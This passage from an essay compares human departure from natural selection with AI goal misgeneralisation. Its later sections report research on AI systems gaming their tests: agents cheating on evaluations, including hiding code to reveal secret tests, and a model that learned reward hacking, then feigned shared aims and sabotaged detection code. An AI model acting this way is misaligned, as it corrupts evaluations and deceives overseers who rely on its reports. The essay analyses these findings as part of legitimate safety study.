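One person's share of the next generation's genes can rise only if someone else's falls, so people as a whole can do badly on the first yardstick only in comparison with the opportunities they had. The usual example of a neglected opportunity is donating sperm or eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas donors would pay the banks if people wanted above all to spread their genes.

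*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that people pursue reproduction rather well. A comment on the post claims that a man could still raise his fitness by more than 10,000% by having hundreds of children through a British clinic or by private arrangement. For comparison, it puts the advantage of being able to digest milk as an adult, one of the strongest known cases of selection in humans, at about 5%.

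The 10,000% figure is too high for a British clinic. British rules limit each donor to ten families, or 20 children at two per family. For a man who would otherwise have had two, 20 more is a gain of 1,000%. To have hundreds, he would need to donate privately or have his sperm sent abroad, where the limit doesn't apply.

Many men who try to donate also can't. Allan Pacey and colleagues (2023) followed nearly 12,000 men who applied to a large sperm bank in Denmark and the United States, and fewer than 4% of them became donors. Some had health problems or poor sperm, which isn't evidence of what they wanted. But more than half withdrew, missed appointments or didn't reply, which men who cared above all about their reproductive fitness would not have done.

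Sperm donation also could not offer many men this opportunity at once. Donated sperm, eggs and embryos together led to about 4,100 British births in 2019, and Britain has roughly 12 million men of donor age. If 1% of them competed for those births, each would have a child about once every thirty years on average. The gain is enormous only because so few men want it. The price is therefore the most telling part of the example, since fitness maximisers would compete fiercely for places and the banks could charge for them. Egg donation is weaker evidence, because it requires weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation.

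A few men have fathered very large numbers of children through sperm donation or fertility treatment. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children, and dynomight mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm on patients and fathered more than 90. Even these cases don't clearly show a desire for fitness. Meijer said he wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise have children, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who try to spread their genes are really trying to beat the competition.

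*The curious case* suggests that most men aren't interested in donating sperm because having 16 descendants may feel no better than having three. For most of history, hardly anyone could have raised 16 children, so a desire that was satisfied after a few would have done little to reduce reproductive success. Donation also doesn't provide most of what people want from parenthood, because someone else brings up the child.

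### Children without DNA

People who have children also spread their DNA, so we can't tell from their behaviour which of the two they want. Yudkowsky and Soares try to separate them with an imaginary treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells, makes the child immune to all illness and leaves its personality unchanged. They expect a few parents to refuse at first but nearly everyone to accept eventually, and they infer that people want children and families, not copies of their genes.

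The example is well designed in one respect, because the parents give up nothing except the DNA. Soares's 2022 essay included a harsher offer, in which you would be killed and something built from your atoms would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Nearly everyone would refuse that, but even someone who cared quite a lot about spreading their genes would refuse if they also wanted to stay alive.

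However, the answer to the DNA question is only a prediction, because nobody has offered parents the treatment. People's answers about the experience machine also changed a great deal with the wording.

Some real choices in fertility medicine can be compared with the imaginary treatment. Couples in which the man had very few sperm once had to use a donor if they wanted a pregnancy. In the 1990s doctors learned to inject a single sperm directly into an egg, and most such couples switched to the new method, even though the woman had to go through IVF. They evidently cared whether the child was genetically the father's, which is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that most people don't seem to care about genetic fitness at all "in the deep sense". But a donor's child also lacks the father's looks and temperament, whereas the imaginary treatment leaves the child's personality as it was.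 Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may want to pass on some of their traits, so the couples' choice fits their prediction if the couples cared about the resemblance.

It is also unclear that a child without DNA would count as a failure to reproduce. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the history of life is equally consistent with selection for copies of DNA molecules and selection for copies of the same information in any format that works like DNA. Both descriptions fit everything that has happened so far, but they have different implications for the treated child. If the new machinery carried the parents' hereditary information and the child could pass it on, the parents' heredity would continue without the DNA molecule. The example is much stronger if the information disappears too, but Yudkowsky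 and Soares don't specify whether it does.

### Success by number

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment* that the outcome should be judged by the number of copies of human genes. On that measure, humans exceed a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. The arithmetic is right, since there are over eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He thinks it doesn't matter that individuals use condoms or leave no children, because many individuals in every species fail to reproduce, and selection works through those failures.

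Cannell's standard for failure is extinction. He argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we should find the ruined cities of intelligent dinosaurs that died out. The lack of such ruins is weak evidence against this, because we would also find none if that kind of intelligence had hardly ever evolved.

The size of a population is also a poor guide to what its members want. Chickens outnumber people by more than three to one because people like to eat them. One commenter on Cannell's post prefers to measure success by total body mass, but concedes that cattle outweigh humans for the same reason. The human population grew mainly because fewer people died young as food, sanitation and medicine improved. People wanted those improvements for their own sake, and the extra copies of their genes were a by-product.

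In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell continued the argument with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. TekhneMakre says that technology has made people powerful, so for the time being there are more copies of their DNA, and that we learn what people want by watching what they do once they no longer need power for something else. Cannell objects that "for the time being" assumes a future decline that hasn't happened. He is right that a forecast isn't evidence for itself. But what people say they want is evidence we have now, and births have already fallen well below replacement in many of the countries where people have the most freedom to choose.

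### A gene that spreads and ruins the species

The other objection to using population size as the standard is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they increase the population. An exchange under Cannell's post illustrates the difference with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less, but every copy of it makes every member of the species reproduce slightly more.

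Suppose, for example, that animals reproduce without mating and each leave one surviving offspring, so the population is steady. Carriers of A always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers. As A spreads, every animal has fewer offspring, with the reduction proportional to the share of carriers and reaching 20% once all the animals carry A.

| Share carrying A | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier |
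|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Almost all | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Carriers of A do better than non-carriers in every row, so A keeps spreading. If 1% of the animals start with it, half will have it after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. By then the population is shrinking by about 12% per generation, and a million animals would die out in little more than another hundred generations. Gene B would have made the species more numerous, but it disappears because its carriers always do worse than their neighbours.

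In the original version, the harm depends on the number of copies of A, not on the share of animals that carry it. A would still outcompete the alternatives, but the harm would ease as the animals became scarcer, so the population might settle at a lower level instead of dying out.

Real species do something similar. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, takes an example from an evolution textbook by Douglas Futuyma and Mark Kirkpatrick. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water and nutrients. Once all the plants have trunks, they shade each other and have less energy left for fruit, so each leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

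Cannell replies that both species and genes compete. A gene that does too much damage wipes out its own species, and organisms have evolved defences against many kinds of selfish gene. Another commenter objects that relative frequency can't be the right measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would score perfectly if all ten survivors carried it. But that result is absurd only if selection is supposed to benefit the species. TekhneMakre answers Cannell that nearly all of the selection that produces something as complicated as a brain happens between rivals within a species. If so, the size of the human population is a real success, but selection was mostly not for population size.

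### Moths and their breeder

Sotala doubts that selection was ever for fitness. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour, which depends on one gene with a light and a dark version. At first 60% of the gene copies are light. He breeds from all 36 of the moths with two light copies, three-quarters of the 48 with one of each, and half of the 16 with two dark copies. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the 120 original light copies produce 5,400 and the 80 dark copies produce 2,600. Fitness, measured as new copies per original copy, is therefore 45 for the light version and 32.5 for the dark.

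Sotala writes that it would be odd to say that someone who breeds moths for lightness is breeding for fitness. The fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness. The equations are the same if birds do the selecting. In England, birds ate more of the dark moths until factory soot blackened the trees, then more of the light ones, and then more of the dark ones again when the air became cleaner. Selection therefore favoured no single trait consistently, so one should ask whether people still have the particular traits it did favour.

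Sotala thinks they mostly do. He and others argue that people have always weighed children against their other desires, as foragers did through infanticide. By this third standard, modern people have departed very little from what they were selected for.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied that the two moth stories have different causes. The breeder starts with a preference for light moths and arranges for them to reproduce. In nature there is no such preference, and light or dark moths became common depending on which colour helped them survive and reproduce. The favoured colour changed twice but the reason for favouring it stayed the same, so it is reasonable to say that selection is for survival and reproduction.

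Gao's argument is stronger, because his description predicts which colour will spread after the soot arrives, which a list of the traits that selection has favoured so far does not. But his point is about how to describe selection, so it doesn't refute Sotala's observation about people. Gao agrees that people have the same desires as their ancestors, and denies only that this is reassuring, because the desires now have different effects.

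### A weak argument and a strong one

Gao's reply led Sotala to separate two arguments that he thought people were confusing. The weak argument is that a desire keeps producing the same behaviour even if new conditions change the results, so behaviour may depart from its original function by an amount that nobody knows in advance. The strong argument is that human behaviour has already departed beyond recognition from what selection favoured, so we should expect the same of anything else that a selection process shapes. Sotala accepts the weak argument and rejects the strong one.

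Gao answers that he needs only the weak one, because the departure can be sudden. Some desires, such as the urge to blink, largely determine what a person does. Others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave the method to the person's intelligence. For nearly all of history nobody could rid the world of a disease. Then, within a couple of centuries, people developed vaccines, set up international organisations and eradicated smallpox. To an outside observer, humans would have seemed to suddenly acquire a new drive, although their motives were ancient.

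Sotala thinks this example supports his side. Ancient people who heard about magicians working together to destroy a disease for ever might ask why the magicians bothered to cure other tribes, but they would easily understand the motive. He sees no reason to call a change in behaviour a radical break if it still makes sense in terms of the original desires.

Sotala asks whether our ancestors would recognise our motives, while Gao asks whether the results are still the same. An ancestor would easily understand a couple in Seoul who stop at one child because they want the child to do well, but choices like theirs lead to a birth rate far below replacement. Natural selection depends only on results. Even by that standard, "beyond recognition" is an exaggeration for humanity as a whole, which still has about enough children to replace itself, many of them planned.

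### Status and other sub-goals

Dynomight applies the fourth yardstick by giving made-up scores out of 10 to seven sub-goals from a 2010 revision of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Status gets 10, physical needs 9.5, self-protection 9, finding a mate and keeping one 8 each, parenting 7 and friendship 6. The average is 8.2.

The average would be hard to interpret even if the scores were real. It treats the sub-goals as interchangeable, so a passion for status makes up for a lack of interest in children. If the sub-goals were steps that all had to succeed, the right method would be to multiply the scores, which gives about 23%. Neither calculation is right, because some sub-goals matter much more to reproduction than others.

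The result also depends on which sub-goals are chosen, and Dynomight notes that one could prove anything by choosing whatever people do now. People love watching short videos, but that doesn't make video-watching a successfully instilled goal. Dynomight therefore includes only things that plausibly helped our ancestors reproduce, but still finds a large omission, because none of the seven sub-goals would lead anyone to a sperm bank. Dynomight concludes that people pursue the sub-goals well, but that the sub-goals no longer add up to reproduction.

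Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that selection gave humans a desire for status that still guides them well. The marks of status vary widely between cultures, yet people reliably learn the local ones, and some seek prestige by spending decades on careers that no hunter-gatherer could have imagined. Tyre later called the post badly written and restated its point more narrowly. He had believed that selection could attach desires only to things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin. That would explain why a man may still find a woman attractive after learning that she is infertile. But status can't be defined by a list of sights and sounds, and people compete for it even on internet forums where they never see each other. Selection can therefore apparently produce a desire for something quite abstract.

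This bears on whether a mind could have fitness as its goal, a question on which Yudkowsky disagrees with Tooby and Cosmides. If fitness is not too abstract to be a goal, selection must have failed to give us that goal for some other reason, perhaps because our ancestors had no concept of fitness.

Commenters gave Tyre two good reasons for caution. The first is that people may define status as whatever humans turn out to compete for, which would guarantee that the desire for it looks intact. One commenter says he did not want more grooming after learning that it marks status among some primates. The second is that the desire may lack a single target. Another commenter accepts that people plan for status over many years, but doubts that they pursue one precise target rather than a loose collection of related ones. Byrnes, who traces the desire to a built-in reward for other people's approval,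 thinks that flattering digital friends could one day satisfy it without giving people any real standing. *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that the way our brains detect status has shaped much of modern life, for better and for worse.

Even if Tyre is entirely right, the desire for status has survived better than its function, since status no longer brought the Quebec men Pérusse studied more children. The desire has decoupled from its function, so humans' high scores by this standard don't contradict their low scores by the first.

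### Can natural selection have a goal?

Much of the argument treats natural selection as though it had intentions that people could obey or betray. According to Wilson's review, the philosopher Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent, which is often justified, and treating selection itself as one, which often leads to confusion. Okasha also finds no general proof that selection maximises fitness. Biologists have to check case by case whether an organism's traits promote its fitness.

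Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, holds that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. An ant infected with a liver fluke fails this test. By day it forages for its colony, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and so help the parasite complete its life cycle. Wilson objects that unity is a matter of degree, and that we regard people as agents despite much inner conflict.

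Meeting the condition doesn't mean that the organism wants to be fit. A worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers, and biologists may say that it wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead. They mean that the behaviour evolved because it had that effect. In the same sense, one could say that people's goal is to spread their genes, but that would describe their evolutionary history, not what they have in mind.

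Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright in which the goal of a behaviour differs from its function. Some plankton move up and down during the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. Constant light is the goal, as one can show by moving a lamp, but the function is probably to avoid predators. If a lamp led the plankton into danger, nobody would regard that as a betrayal of what the behaviour was selected for.

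TekhneMakre reached a similar view in the dialogue with Cannell. He gave up saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no picture of the future that humans could fail to match. He proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for a case in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. The objection that evolution doesn't want anything doesn't apply to this term, because it attributes no intentions to evolution.

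### What holds on every yardstick

People want particular things, such as food, status and children, and hardly anyone wants above all to spread their genes. Cannell comes closest to denying this, arguing that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had defined it. But that man wanted his family to prosper, and the other side calls that desire a proxy. Both sides should be able to accept Byrnes's suggestion that a process that selects for something may produce agents that want it, but doesn't have to.

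The weak argument also holds. The same desires can help people reproduce much more in some conditions than in others, whether one counts genes, people or births. By Cannell's own measure, for example, the wish to keep one's children alive and give them a good start multiplied the population when medicine improved, but it is now part of the reason many couples have only one or two children.

The strong argument that humans have departed from what they were selected for holds only if people are compared with what a determined fitness maximiser could achieve. By that standard nearly every human who ever lived has failed, including those who had eight children and no contraception. The opposite conclusion, that humans are a triumph of natural selection, depends just as heavily on measuring success by population size. Neither conclusion should carry much weight in an argument about other agents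 unless it comes with a reason for preferring its standard.

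## Do trained AI systems show the same pattern?

The argument about what to measure drift against is easier to settle for AI systems, because their developers can say what they were trying to produce. But people often use the same words for three different failures.

In reward hacking, a system scores well on its training or test signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. If this happens during training, the signal is at fault, and the system is becoming what the training selects for. Similarly, a farmer who used a faulty scale to choose breeding sheep would select any sheep that made the scale read high, whether or not it was heavy. Natural selection has no equivalent fault, because leaving descendants isn't an imperfect measure of some further goal.

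In goal misgeneralisation, the training signal may be flawless. The system learns to pursue something that occurred alongside the intended goal in training, and it continues to pursue it competently in new conditions where the two no longer occur together. This is much closer to people's liking for sugar. The nearest match to sucralose would be a system that seeks out or makes a substitute for what its training taught it to value.

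### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was the only thing that earned a reward. During training the coin always lay at the far right, and reaching it ended the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

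An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so the raw score is misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

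Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is more like the human case. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then made keys twice as common as chests. The agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Keys had been scarce in training, as sugar was for our ancestors, and the agent had not learned when to stop collecting them.

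In a third game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training had favoured colour over shape, so someone who knew only the training would have had to guess which it would choose, rather like Yudkowsky's aliens trying to predict ice cream.

These are small agents in artificial games, and Langosco and colleagues define goals only by behaviour. They admit that other goals could explain the same behaviour, such as heading for a tall wall instead of moving right, though further tests favoured moving right. But the experiments show that an agent can learn to pursue something else even when its reward is correct and has no flaw to exploit.

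### Too much optimisation of a learned reward

Developers can't ask a person to judge every answer a language model gives during training. Instead, they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. If the language model becomes too good at getting high scores, its answers may get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human judges, and called its scores the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a language model's answers against one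 of the smaller reward models, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

The curves were regular enough to fit with simple formulas. Let $d$ measure how far optimisation has moved the language model's answers from where they started (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the method is to generate many answers and keep the one that the small reward model likes best, the gold score is

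$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

while for reinforcement learning it is

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at half the distance at which the improvement would be gone under the first formula, and at about 37% of that distance under the second. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from trials with up to 1,000 answers to choose from, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

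Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its score on the flawed reward and its gold score was almost the same. So the more capable model did not exploit the flawed reward more than the weaker one, at least over this fairly narrow range.

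Later work has found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, although GPT-4, another language model, replaced the human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and added the amount of preference data to the formula, which then fitted the results very closely.

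Reward models still make mistakes that a language model could learn to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and an answer designed to fool them. Each model's average rate of picking the good answer fell between 67.5% and 84.1%, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones. One model picked the good answer 21% of the time when hedges had been removed from the bad one.

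In all of these experiments, the measure used in training was faulty. The experiments show that Goodhart's law applies to AI training in practice and can cause harm, not just wasted effort, but not what a system will pursue after training ends.

### Cheating that outlasts training

Reward hacking becomes more relevant to the human case if a system learns it in training and carries it into other situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave an experimental model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers'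 aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The training rewarded the same actions both times, so what a system learns depends on more than which actions are rewarded. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so we can't infer from the study how often this happens in ordinary training.

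Smaller models show a simpler kind of carry-over. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat under an automatically checked reward also cheated on two other sets of programming problems. They cheated less on the harder set, possibly because it was also harder to cheat successfully there. During training, the models had started cheating at about the time their real performance levelled off or began to fall.

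Cheating is now common enough to interfere with measuring what the best systems can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would take, that the system completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task prohibited. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. Its detected rate of cheating was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how one treats those attempts:

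| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It also says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

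METR wasn't training the model, so the model could not have learned to cheat from METR's scores. One natural explanation is that OpenAI's training rewarded passing tests, which usually required working code, and that the model now tries to pass tests whether or not the code works. That would be goal misgeneralisation. But outsiders can't inspect the training, and a model might also cheat because it has misread what the task allows.

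### Does cheating increase with capability?

Several studies find that more capable models cheat less, the opposite of what we should see if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the gap widens as agents get more options. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents visible tests and then runs hidden tests of the same specification. Strong and weak models nearly all pass the visible tests, but stronger models do better on the hidden ones, so the difference between their two scores is smaller, though never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that reward hacking became less common with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. It also depended heavily on how clear the problem was. Three commercial coding agents each wrote the expected answers into the program for at most 2.1% of 145 clear problems, but for 22% to 44% of nine ambiguous ones.

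*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) finds that violations generally increased from one release to the next. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, the rate rose from 1.28% for GPT-5.5 to 12.82% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models showed smaller increases, from 1.49% for Opus 4.8 to 4.48% for Opus 5, and from 1.49% for Fable 5 to 2.99% for Fable 5.1. These percentages are consistent with very small counts. The OpenAI figures match a rise from one case in 78 to ten, which is substantial, but the Anthropic figures match rises from one case in 67 to three and to two, which could easily be chance. The models also didn't all have the same access to the internet or to a project's history, where they might find a solution.

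The difficulty of the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on twenty tasks, and found that more of the models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they could do. A model that can solve a problem honestly has little reason to cheat on it. If people give better models harder work, the rate of cheating could fall on any fixed set of tasks and still stay level in practice. *EvilGenie* can't rule this out either. Models that know more also know more ways to cheat. One model in *Coding or Cheating?* reasoned that benchmarks usually copy a project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, and that the fix might still be in the project's stored history.

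Training can matter more than capability. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its additional reinforcement learning, cheated only 0.6% of the time. It treats this comparison as suggestive and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from rates measured on different models. So far, nobody has found a rule that predicts whether a new model will cheat more or less than its predecessor.

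### Artificial stimuli for language models

Researchers can now build artificial stimuli for language models, much as Tinbergen did for gull chicks, and can automate the search for them. The main study, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), tested 56 models.

In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams describes how the researchers first found out what the models prefer. They showed a model two conversations, presented as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They used many such choices to calculate a score for each kind of experience. Creative work and thanks from the user scored well, while abuse and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored badly.

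The researchers then searched for inputs that would win as many of these choices as possible, and called the results "euphorics". They used reinforcement learning to find text euphorics. The one for the model Qwen 2.5 72B describes sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. They made image euphorics by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the model's preference for the image. According to the Center for AI Safety, people see only noise in these images, but models describe kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a baby.

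The search used only the models' choices between pairs, but the euphorics also made models report a better mood and write more cheerfully, without lowering their scores on tests of ability. The Center for AI Safety reports that some models preferred a euphoric about a cosy afternoon to curing cancer. In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, the journalist Catherina Gioino (2026) describes an experiment in which models could choose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered a euphoric. They eventually chose it most of the time. When researchers promised them another dose, models also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

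This looks very much like a supernormal stimulus. Like Tinbergen's striped rod, the image euphorics don't resemble what they stand for. But researchers have long used the same technique to make image classifiers mislabel pictures. A model that treats noise as a picture of kittens may just be misidentifying it, like the beetle on the beer bottle. Misidentification can't explain the text euphorics, which are ordinary descriptions of pleasant things.

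Williams doubts that the study measures pleasure. The scores could reflect preferences, judgements about which conversations are appropriate, or a model's idea of how the character it is playing would feel. The models' ratings of their own happiness correlated with their choices at only 0.47 on average. In another test, models that were able to end a conversation tended to end the kinds they scored as unpleasant. But this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others, and Williams suggests that they may do so because they have learned that the content is forbidden.

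Whether a model feels pleasure matters little to the question of substitutes, because a stable preference would be enough. There is some evidence for such a preference. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in one model that tracked its preferences between tasks, and that strengthening the pattern changed the model's choices. The same intervention had no effect in a larger model. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) defends this kind of research and proposes three tests for deciding when a system has such a state.

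A more serious problem is that the models may be role-playing. A model playing someone who has tried a wonderful drug will ask for more of it, whatever the model itself prefers. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised this possibility with Gioino. Richard Ren, one of the study's researchers, accepts that training may have taught models to perform these reactions, but thinks some of their behaviour is unlikely to have come from training.

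Even if the preferences are real, nobody has established what they were selected for. A language model's liking for sunlight and fresh bread may come only from the human writing it learned from, so unlike people's liking for sweetness, it may never have had a function to lose. To show decoupling, an experiment would have to start with a preference that developers had deliberately trained because it went with something useful, and then find an input that satisfied the preference without providing the useful thing. The researchers also made the euphorics themselves, so although the models chose them when offered, as rats press a lever for electrical brain stimulation, they didn't invent them as people invented ice cream.

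### Can developers repair the link?

The failure in CoinRun was easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere. The 2023 follow-up used a different training method, and its agent turned back for a coin it had passed. A similar failure in a maze was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese always was, and it kept relying on location until they varied the cheese's position over a fairly large area. All of these corrections also required someone to know which proxy the agent was following.

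*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the broadest attempt at repair in language models. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, trying them on a small model for about half an hour at a time, and sharing the scores. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

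Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise three to five different tests at once. When they used only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Goodhart's law would lead us to expect this, since it is harder to raise several unrelated scores than one without changing the behaviour behind them.

The agents were also optimising a measure, and Chen and colleagues confirmed that they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of the test into its training data or tried to mislead the program that checked its plans. None of the final methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

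Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people rely on. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the same ten problems, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their improvements survive further reinforcement learning. Their approach also needs a test for each failure, so it can't be applied to failures nobody has noticed yet.

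Commercial systems also show some evidence of repair. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones, although the Terminal-Bench figures suggest it hasn't gone away entirely. A fall in detected cheating can be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR says it might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the model could have learned to hide it.

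## Do the differences between evolution and AI training break the inference?

Most critics of Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people use contraception and that an AI can learn the wrong goal. They object to inferring the second from the first. Natural selection could change only genes, could not prepare people for things that did not exist yet, and needed many generations to respond to anything new. If human desires diverged from what they were selected for because of these limits, and AI training doesn't share them, the human case is weak evidence about AI.

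### Developers who watch and retrain

The philosopher William MacAskill made this objection in a short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI developers want their systems to behave well in new surroundings, whereas natural selection had no aim, in any meaningful sense, of producing creatures that would keep maximising their fitness in new surroundings. Developers can test a system in a huge range of situations, including some designed to make it fail, shape its behaviour in detail during training, and partly examine its internal workings. They can also train away a general desire for power or self-copying, which natural selection rewards. MacAskill still puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10%.

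Developers' good intentions matter only if they act on them. Perhaps the most useful thing they can do is include a future substitute in training. Natural selection could not do this with sucralose, but the CoinRun researchers did something similar when they moved the coin in a few training levels.

This works only for situations that somebody has thought of and can stage. Situations in which an AI has great power are especially hard to stage. Developers could try to convince an AI that it had taken over the world, but a capable system might not believe them. They could also increase its power gradually, but its behaviour with a little power may not show what it would do with a lot.

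Jeremy Gillen, who researches how to make an AI's goals match what its developers intend, replied that MacAskill had misread the argument. On Gillen's reading, the comparison with evolution is meant to show only that the link between what a process trains for and what the resulting mind wants is complicated and poorly understood. The book reaches its much stronger conclusion by adding that some unwanted preferences are hard to notice or remove, and that some appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own goals or built other AIs. MacAskill's list of tools might help with noticing and removing unwanted preferences, but Gillen thinks it doesn't address the ones that appear late.

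Another researcher objected that the book is much less precise than Gillen's version of the argument, and that few readers would interpret it as Gillen does. Gillen's version is still the better one to assess. The human case partly supports the premise about late problems, since people's indifference to fitness mattered much less before they had modern technology. But it doesn't show that the problem was hard to notice, because anyone able to interview a hunter-gatherer would have learned immediately that he had never heard of fitness.

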